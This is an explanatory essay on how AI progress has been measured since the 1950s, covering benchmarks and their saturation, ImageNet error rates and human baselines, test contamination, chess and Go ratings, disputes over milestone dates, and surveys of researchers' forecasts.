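# Measuring the history of AI: capability, reception and economic impact since the 1950s

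## What is measured, and why long records are hard to keep

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks people normally do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Since then, researchers, journalists and economists have tried to work out how fast it is advancing, using test scores, lists of famous firsts, computing budgets, counts of newspaper articles, surveys of users and national productivity statistics. Their results often differ on when progress happened and how fast it was, partly because the phrase "AI progress" covers at least five different things.

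### Five meanings of "AI progress"

Inputs are the money, data and computing power that go into AI. Capability is what the best systems can do. Attention is how much people write and talk about AI. Use is how many people and organisations work with it, and how often. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, productivity, wages or jobs.

One publication can mix several kinds of measure. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress*, a news summary of a yearly report from Stanford University, puts American investment in AI at $285.9 billion and the reach of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at 53% of the population. The first figure is an input and the second is a measure of use, so neither measures what any system can do.

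The history of machines that read images shows that many years can separate the five. On 7 July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt gave the first public demonstration of the perceptron, an early neural network, in Washington, D.C. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, a five-ton IBM 704 computer simulated Rosenblatt's planned hardware and performed a very simple image-recognition task. Public attention came within a week. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recounts that the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" six days later. Practical capability took three more decades. In 1989 a team at Bell Labs under Yann LeCun trained a network to read handwritten ZIP codes from American mail. Widespread adoption followed in the early 1990s, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify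 handwritten characters*. Dating the economic effect would require postal accounts that show when sorting a letter became measurably cheaper.

Attention can also fall short of capability. At the start of September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A week later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof "hardly caused a stir". Using headlines to measure capability would overstate what AI could do in 1958 and miss this advance in 2026.

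### Neural networks, training and testing

Most of the AI systems in today's news are neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs (such as the brightness of each spot in a picture), the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant that shifts the total up or down, and $f$ is a simple rule such as "output 1 if the total is above zero, otherwise 0". People find the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. In training, the network produces an answer for an example, a person or a program compares it with the right answer, and a fixed procedure adjusts the weights so that the next attempt should be closer.

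People could watch the perceptron learn. Rosenblatt's Mark I, a room-sized machine developed at Cornell University, had 400 light sensors. Smithsonian magazine describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher projects slides of faces and works two switches, one for "man / woman" and one for "wrong / right". The machine classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. When the researcher signals "wrong", the machine's weights change.

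The Mark I imitated a single neuron. A network with layers of units between the input and the output can do far more, but it raises a puzzle: when the final answer is wrong, which of the units in the middle was at fault? Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the solution that became standard. Let $E$ be the total error, which one gets by squaring the differences between actual and desired outputs and adding them up. For every weight in the network, calculus gives the rate at which $E$ would change if that weight changed slightly. A computer works out these rates layer by layer, starting at the output and going backwards, and then moves each weight a small step ($\varepsilon$ sets its size) in the direction that lowers the error:

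$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

After many repetitions, the middle units, called hidden units, come to respond to useful features of the task that nobody specified in advance. Rumelhart and colleagues said that creating new features distinguishes their method from the perceptron's simpler procedure.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them is little evidence that it can handle new ones. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training, called the test set, and report the error rate, the share of these the network gets wrong. For the ZIP-code reader, LeCun's team had 9,298 handwritten digits from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. They trained on 7,291 of them and tested on the other 2,007. They also added printed digits to both sets, using different fonts in each.

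Even this small experiment has two reported results. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports an error rate of 1% with about 9% of the digits rejected, meaning that the network gave no answer for them. Guinness World Records gives a success rate of 95%, which is an error rate of 5%. Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule, because a system that can skip hard cases will make fewer mistakes than one that has to answer every time. Comparing the 1989 system with a later one therefore requires knowing which rule applied. A perfect score was also unrealistic, since the paper notes that both the training and test sets contained digits that were ambiguous, impossible to classify or wrongly labelled.

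### A short chronology

Histories of neural networks usually pass through most of these dates; the entries for 2026 are too recent to have settled.

- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt demonstrates the perceptron.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of such machines.
- 1986: Rumelhart and colleagues publish back-propagation in the journal *Nature*.
- 1989: LeCun, Boser and colleagues, in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, describe a network that reads handwritten digits.
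- 1997: Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduce the LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech or text.
- 2012: AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, wins the ImageNet competition in classifying photographs.
- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
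- September 2026: OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.
- November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread.

### Tests wear out

No single test can measure progress across all of those dates, because no test stays informative for that long. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) is useful only while the best systems still fail a fair part of it. Once they all score near the top, which researchers call saturation, the benchmark no longer shows further improvement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that better systems clear the easy questions first, so only a shrinking set of hard questions separates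 one system from another. Researchers respond by writing a harder test, as they did when SuperGLUE succeeded GLUE, an earlier collection of English-language tasks, and then the new test saturates too.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They tested whether the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks was larger than chance would produce. On 29 of them, the gap was small enough for the researchers to rate saturation as high or very high. That count should be treated with some caution because it depends on their assumption about chance error. When they varied the assumption, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

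Saturation depended less on age than one might expect. Among benchmarks no more than two years old, 42.9% had already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. The sample may also understate saturation among older tests, because Akhtar and colleagues needed up-to-date scores from several models, and a benchmark that everyone had stopped running years ago was unlikely to be included. The rate among young tests matters more here, because a record meant to cover seventy years needs tests that stay useful for much longer than two.

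The useful life of a test may be getting even shorter. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also the source of the investment and usage figures above, evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions designed to be hard for AI. The report's chart of the best AI scores as a percentage of human performance starts with ImageNet in 2012 and continues to 2025 only by adding ten other tests, which range from reading comprehension to operating a computer. Together the curves look like one continuous rise, but they measure different abilities against different groups of people.

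Scores can also be wrong before a test saturates. If test questions or their answers end up in a system's training data, which researchers call contamination, the score rises with no matching gain in ability. Some questions are also faulty. Stanford HAI cites rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The 42% figure is probably too high, because the chart behind it plots "precision@50". That term normally means the share of real faults among the fifty questions a screening method ranks as most suspicious, which would be much higher than the share in the whole test.

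### The meaning of "AI" shifts

Newspaper counts and funding tables depend on search terms, and the terms have changed over time. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) lists three successive names for research on neural networks: cybernetics from the 1940s to the 1960s, connectionism in the 1980s and 1990s, and deep learning from 2006. Searching old archives for "deep learning" will therefore miss LeCun's ZIP-code reader, a multi-layer network trained by back-propagation that would count as deep learning today. Searching for "artificial intelligence" also misses relevant work, because researchers often used other labels during the AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest, and because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably, which is known as the AI effect.

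Even with an agreed definition of AI, it can be unclear whether a given achievement counts as AI's. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The day after its release, a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct and congratulated Alpöge without mentioning AI. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, wrote that Alpöge had found the proof working with Claude. Neither the date nor the correctness of the proof is in dispute, but a historian listing AI achievements from the joint statement alone would leave it out.

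### Hindsight chooses the entries

Chronologies usually list back-propagation under 1986, but three surveys of the field give earlier dates. *A Decade of Deep Learning* (2024) credits it to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) to Paul Werbos in 1974, and *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1985. The dates can differ without any of them being a mistake, because working out a method and persuading other researchers to adopt it are separate events, and a list with one line per idea has room for only one. The choice affects any calculation based on the date. The time from back-propagation to a working ZIP-code reader is 19 years counting from Linnainmaa's work and three counting from 1986.

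The 2026 entries already show the same compression. A line reading "OpenAI solves Navier–Stokes" leaves out other people's earlier work on the problem. Hours before OpenAI announced its result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he had made with Alpöge. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity that their work followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

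Work missing from the record is harder to notice. Smithsonian magazine points out that for years it looked as though other kinds of machine intelligence would win, above all programs that followed "if-then" rules people had written one by one. By the late 1980s expert systems, which applied such rules to specialist knowledge, had grown into a billion-dollar industry. A careful observer listing milestones in 1988 would surely have given expert systems several entries and might have given neural networks one or two. The standard chronology of neural networks omits expert systems, and it includes the LSTM largely because of what other people later did with it. A record built this way makes the path to the present look straighter than it was. It also can't be used to estimate how often promising results lead nowhere, because it leaves out the ones that did.

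## Fixed tests and the error-rate record

A shared test scores every entrant under the same rule, so it records the failed attempts that lists of milestones leave out. In the 2014 round of the ImageNet photograph competition, the winning program got 6.7% of the pictures wrong. The organisers also published the score of an entry that got 99.5% wrong, about what random guessing would produce under the contest's rules.

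The statistician David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* lists what a prediction contest needs: a public set of training examples with correct answers, competitors who try to predict those answers, and a referee who scores each program on test examples the competitors never see. If the referee keeps the same test and scoring rule and accepts entries year after year, the best scores form a time series. Common training data stop a team from winning just because it collected more examples, and the hidden test stops it from winning by memorising answers. The remaining differences in score come mostly from the methods, although some teams also have more computing power.

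### From punch cards to the common task

In the late 1950s several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters, but each had tested only its own method. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs tried to compare them. They asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method read hand-printed characters with 78.4% accuracy. When Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt that method and ran it on their cards, its accuracy was 19.6%.

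Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. Bledsoe then trained his method on characters written by 40 people and tested it on those written by the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

The American government turned this informal habit into a condition of funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. An AI winter followed, and in 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, restarted funding with what became known as the common task method. DARPA set narrow, well-defined problems, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied the test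 data and scored the results. Church and Hestness believe no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the method's principles to Highleyman's doctoral thesis of 1959, but credits DARPA with the authority and money to make them normal practice.

Researchers at first complained about being tested twice a year, and one compared it to being back in first grade. According to *fairness and machine learning* (2021), those who had complained were soon testing themselves every hour. A prototype of TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech with separate training and test parts, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. Around the same time, a graduate student named David Aha put many other datasets online in the UCI repository. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how shared datasets then became central to applied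 machine learning.

The speech programme's error rates don't form one long curve, though. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) recounts that the programme's sponsors kept setting harder tasks. Researchers began the 1990s with an artificial task limited to 1,000 words and went on to unrestricted dictation, broadcast news and spontaneous telephone conversation. The error rate on the current task could therefore rise in years when speech recognition was improving.

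Image researchers kept some of their tests fixed for longer. MNIST, which LeCun and others assembled in the 1990s from digits that NIST had collected, has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A small, fixed test leaves little room to measure further progress once error rates are low. When the best program's error rate is below 0.5%, it misreads fewer than 50 of the test digits.

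### ImageNet and the choice of scale

ImageNet was far larger. The contest ran from 2010 and used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that labelling every object in so many pictures would have cost too much, so each picture has one official label. That creates a problem when a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple. The organisers' solution was to let a program name five categories and to count the picture as correct if any of them matched. Over $N$ test pictures,

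$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j \le 5} d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess $j$ for picture $i$ matches the label and 1 if it doesn't.

The winning scores up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 score comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of last year's error |
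|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

The winning error rate fell by nearly twice as many percentage points in 2012 as in any other year. As a share of the previous year's errors, the 2012 fall ranks third, behind 2015 and 2014. The drop in percentage points shows how many more pictures the winner got right, which for AlexNet was about 9,400 in every 100,000. This measure favours early years because an error rate can't go below zero. After 2014 only 6.7 points remained, so no method could have matched AlexNet's fall. Relative error doesn't have this limit, but it gives a lot of weight to small changes once the error rate is low.

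Comparing entries within a single year gives better grounds for calling 2012 a break. AlexNet's error rate was 37% lower than the runner-up's, whereas the winner's lead was 16% to 17% in the two years before and 9% in the two years after. AlexNet's lead was also the largest of the five years in percentage points, so the choice of scale doesn't matter here. The 2012 runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so no other team had improved on the previous year's best result. A year later, the vast majority of entries used the same kind of network as AlexNet.

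The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced 90 more with dog breeds in 2012. The test has stayed the same only since then, so the fall in the error rate in 2012 coincides with a change of test. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. The runner-up's score is also evidence that the new categories did not make the test much easier, because if they had, the other teams should have improved too.

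Winning scores also come from systems built to win. ResNet's 3.57% came from an ensemble, a system that combines the answers of several networks. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reports that the 2017 winners also used an ensemble and reached 2.251%. One of their networks alone had an error rate of 4.47% on a separate set of pictures, and 18.68% when it was allowed only one guess. All three are frontier error rates for 2017. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films, is a more extreme case. Orr and Kang report that the entry that reached the $1 million target in 2009 combined 104 algorithms, and that Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

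### How long a test lasts

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says the ImageNet classification contest was retired in 2017, seven years after it began. Language tests stopped being useful sooner. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Contextual AI reported that GLUE was saturated within a year of its release and its successor, SuperGLUE, even faster. By 2026, Stanford's AI Index was reporting test lifetimes of months.

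The direction is probably right, but these lifetimes depend on what counts as saturation. Kiela and colleagues count a test as saturated once the best system has passed the human score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a threshold of 80% accuracy, which at least one family of models had reached on nearly all the reasoning tests released before 2025. ImageNet's winners passed 80% in 2012, after two years, just as the test became most informative. They did not pass the usual human score until 2015, after five years.

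Akhtar and colleagues avoid fixed thresholds. Their comparison of the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, on a test with $n$ questions gives an index between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad m = \sqrt{n}.$$

An $S$ near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. Akhtar and colleagues use $\sqrt{n}$ where a textbook formula would have $n$, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 90% and 89%. Their formula gives $S = 0.95$, which they class as very high saturation. With $n$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$, the same scores give 0.005, which they class as very low.

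The index also can't show how long a test lasted, because Akhtar and colleagues examined each test at only one point in time and didn't record when it saturated. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems have similar scores well below the ceiling and a new method may separate them again. Larger tests were less saturated in their data. Tests written by experts also seemed less saturated, but the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older, which may explain part of the difference.

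### Entering too often

A hidden test protects against memorising only if people can't consult it too often. In May 2015 a team at the Chinese company Baidu announced a record ImageNet error of 4.58% in *Deep Image* (2015). ImageNet's organisers (2015) then announced that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit of two a week would have allowed fewer than 50. They declared the results not directly comparable with other people's and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months, and the team apologised.

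On 100,000 pictures, chance typically moves an error rate of 4.6% by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good programs made independent mistakes, the luckiest would have a measured error rate about 0.18 points below its true rate. Baidu's entries were probably near-copies of each other, so they would have gained less from luck. The claimed record beat the previous best by 0.24 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it, but the team could also have used the scores to decide what to try next.

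A slower version of the same problem affects the whole field. Thousands of researchers had tuned programs on the same ImageNet pictures for years, so the programs may have improved only on those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test. They collected photographs from the same website and period, hired workers to check them under the original instructions, and selected 10,000. They modeled the test on the ImageNet set whose answers are public and on which most researchers develop their programs, so any damage from reuse should have been visible there.

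Every program did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% when it had one guess, and from 96% to 90% with five, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the order of the programs hardly changed, and the new scores followed the old ones closely:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

If reuse of the test had caused the drop, recent programs should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning. Instead, they lost slightly less than older ones, with AlexNet's accuracy falling by 12.5 points and the best program's by 10.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder.

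That was puzzling, because they had tried to match the difficulty of the old pictures. They measured how many workers agreed with each picture's label and chose new pictures whose agreement matched that of the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this matching was flawed, because agreement measured with only about ten workers per picture is noisy. The old pictures had already passed a strict selection and the new candidates hadn't, so a new picture's high score was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

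These results are good evidence that ImageNet's rankings and upward trend were real. They also give reason to doubt that a model scoring 96% would be as accurate on photographs in general, since a slight change in how people chose the pictures moved the score by several points.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of their test pictures and found five with wrong labels, or about 0.3%. That hardly matters when the best program is wrong 28% of the time, but by 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and wrong labels could have accounted for about 15% of it. Other labels were correct but incomplete. About a quarter of GoogLeNet's mistakes were on pictures that contained several of the listed objects, often more than the five it could name.

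Because every system faces the same bad labels, the ranking survives until the leaders get close to the highest score the labels allow. Then someone has to go back and check the questions. Akhtar and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on repairing real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working repairs, so part of the plateau in scores came from the marking.

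Contamination is harder to detect. In the main ImageNet track, the organisers supplied the training pictures, so test answers had few ways to leak in. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, where other people may have posted the test questions. Orr and Kang cite a widely used training collection that turned out to contain examples from GLUE.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests, whose answers are hidden, were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn designers not to rely on secrecy alone. This doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because their sample had only four private tests, and a test can saturate simply because models have become good at the task. Replacing the questions regularly is a stronger defence than hiding the answers, but it breaks the time series.

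Fresh questions can also help show whether an old score was inflated, but a lower score on them doesn't prove that it was. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* notes that scores often fall when a new test arrives, and that the cause could be harder questions or contamination of the old test. One way to tell these apart, based on the rebuilt ImageNet test, is to run many models on both versions. Harder questions should lower all the scores in a regular pattern. A model that falls much further than others with the same old score has probably seen the old questions. The comparison fails if all the models have seen the old questions to a similar extent.

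### Two people as the human standard

The human error rate for ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two volunteers practise and then label test pictures, choosing from 1,000 categories with 13 sample photographs each. The first practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second volunteer's mistakes occurred because the right category hadn't come to mind. Of the first volunteer's mistakes, 37% involved fine distinctions such as those between breeds of dog.

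In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, 0.16 points below the volunteer's, and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its subtitle. That lead means very little, because the volunteer labelled only 1,500 pictures and their true error rate could easily be anywhere between 4% and 6%. The end of that year, when ResNet reached 3.57%, is a safer date for when a model overtook this one volunteer.

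The year in which programs beat humans at ImageNet moves by four years depending on which humans one picks. Programs overtook the second volunteer in 2013. On 204 pictures that both people labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%, and no winner reached that level until 2017, though the comparison is rough because those pictures seem to have been easier than average. Akhtar and colleagues respond by leaving human scores out of their definition of saturation. Any comparison with people should at least include who they were and how much they had practised. Russakovsky and colleagues reported both, but most later accounts kept only the 5.1% figure.

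### Trackers that closed

A long record also needs someone to collect the scores. In 2017 Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tried to do this for the whole field. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* merged earlier collections on computer vision, speech recognition, chess and other subjects, and sorted the results by problem, test and date. The project has had no updates since then, and a notice at the top of the page warns readers not to treat it as current. It was incomplete even while it was active, as shown by a log, still on the page, of object-detection scores that the software found and skipped.

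Papers with Code, a website that gathered results from research papers into public rankings, took over much of this work. Kiela and colleagues used it for their 2023 charts, which they drew because their 2021 version was already "hopelessly outdated". Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. Anyone reconstructing the record now has to work from separate leaderboards, many of which are not regularly updated. Akhtar and colleagues found that when a test had several leaderboards, the organisers had often run or marked it differently.

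## Milestones and game ratings

A milestone list needs less upkeep than a leaderboard because each entry is one task and one date. But whoever writes the list has to choose the task, decide what counts as success and find the first time anyone succeeded. Each of these steps can change the date by years.

Most lists start neural networks with Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, puts the first one around 1800 because he counts linear regression, a line-fitting method that Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805. Like a neural network, regression multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, but a definition this broad includes much of ordinary statistics. Schmidhuber credits the first deep learning to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks of many layers,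 one layer at a time, in Soviet Ukraine in 1965.

The date of a milestone can depend on the rule for success, as the Navier–Stokes problem shows. The Clay Mathematics Institute poses this Millennium Prize Problem in four versions. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI's system established the two versions that amount to a disproof. Williams reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November. The milestone is dated 8 September 2026 if any of the institute's versions counts, and ten weeks later if the stronger result is required.

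It can also be hard to identify the first success. Months before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it holds up, the first person to have a proof may not be the first to have published a complete one.

### Chess ratings

Chess has a continuous record as well as famous dates, because players have ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the usual system. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

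$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After a game, player A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score, $E_A$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the change. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, while Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2851. The 51-point gap gives Rybka an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-51/400}) \approx 0.57$, or 57 points from 100 games. With $K = 10$, one win over Kasparov would have raised Rybka's rating by about 4 points.

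The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every computer's rating would not change any prediction about games between computers. Comparing computers with people therefore requires games between the two groups. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose list is the standard record, relies mostly on games between computers, so a gap of 51 points between a computer and a person is small enough to doubt.

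The 1984 rating below comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The others come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI. The last column is calculated from these ratings.

| Year | Program | Rating | Average gain per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | – |
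| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3558 | 47 |

The first row has the weakest support because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. Another unsourced chart rates a machine above 1000 in about 1950. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the later gains to computing power.

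Milestone lists usually date the computer chess milestone to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Three of the six games were draws. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, so this result is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. AI Impacts prefers 2006, when the best computer rating on a Swedish list passed the best human rating. *A closer look at chess scalings* uses the same list and finds that the program Shredder 9 had passed human level by 2005.

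A beginner typically has a chess rating of 800, and an average player about 1500. Machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion if the count ends in 2006, or 40 if it ends in 1997. In the longer count, they took 27 years to get slightly past the average player and another 22 to reach the top. The best program of 2020 would have an expected score of 98% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, the highest any human has reached. Machines probably contributed to that record, since top players now learn from them.

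### Go

The record for Go is less complete. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, perhaps well before. The beginner date is based on informed guesses, because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

Grace dates success at Go to 2017, though popular accounts often date it to March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, which is too short to settle who was stronger. But a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 363 Elo points. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should have been stronger than him. This assumes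 that a lead between two programs carries over to games against people, but the margin is wide enough to make 2017 a safe date.

AI took more than 30 years to progress from beginner to champion level in Go, compared with about 49 years in chess. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Go figure is a minimum. AI Impacts gives three years for ImageNet, but that covers progress from untrained to trained human level, a much narrower range than beginner to world champion.

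### 2011 or 2012?

The usual date for the deep-learning breakthrough in computer vision is 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a laboratory in Switzerland, argues that his group made the breakthrough in 2011. That year his colleague Dan Cireșan and others won a German traffic-sign recognition contest with deep networks trained on graphics chips, as AlexNet later was. Their system got about 0.5% of the pictures wrong, while people averaged about 1.2%. The group also won a Chinese handwriting contest in 2011 and two biomedical imaging contests in 2012, before the ImageNet results came out.

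Those who date the milestone to 2012 can reply that these tasks were narrow. The traffic-sign contest had 43 kinds of sign, designed to be easy to tell apart. ImageNet had 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs and about thirty times as many training pictures. Neural networks had also been reading digits since 1989, so success on a restricted set of symbols was less surprising. AlexNet also changed what other researchers did, as the next year's ImageNet entries showed.

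Critics also object that Schmidhuber is judging his own work. He quotes the complaint that "you are part of history not a historian" and answers that he has a duty to document what he knows, even if this creates an apparent conflict of interest. The objection also applies to the other side, since LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote a widely read review of deep learning in 2015 and had all worked on these methods.

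The order of events supports Schmidhuber. The milestone dates to 2011 if it means the first deep network to beat people in an image-recognition contest, and to 2012 if it means the first to win on a large and varied set of photographs, or the result that convinced the field. A list of capabilities should probably include both, because the 2011 result came first and ImageNet was a harder test.

### Asking researchers to date milestones

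Disputes like this one arise partly because people decide what counts as reaching a milestone only after the event. Surveys of AI researchers define milestones in advance. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so as few as 24 people answered some questions. Grace and colleagues also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

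*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports two more, with about 250 estimates for each task in the 2023 round.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds: all tasks | Even odds: all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
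| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 definition was looser because it also accepted "almost every" task. The last two columns should be nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet they differ by about 70 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have changed how respondents thought about it.

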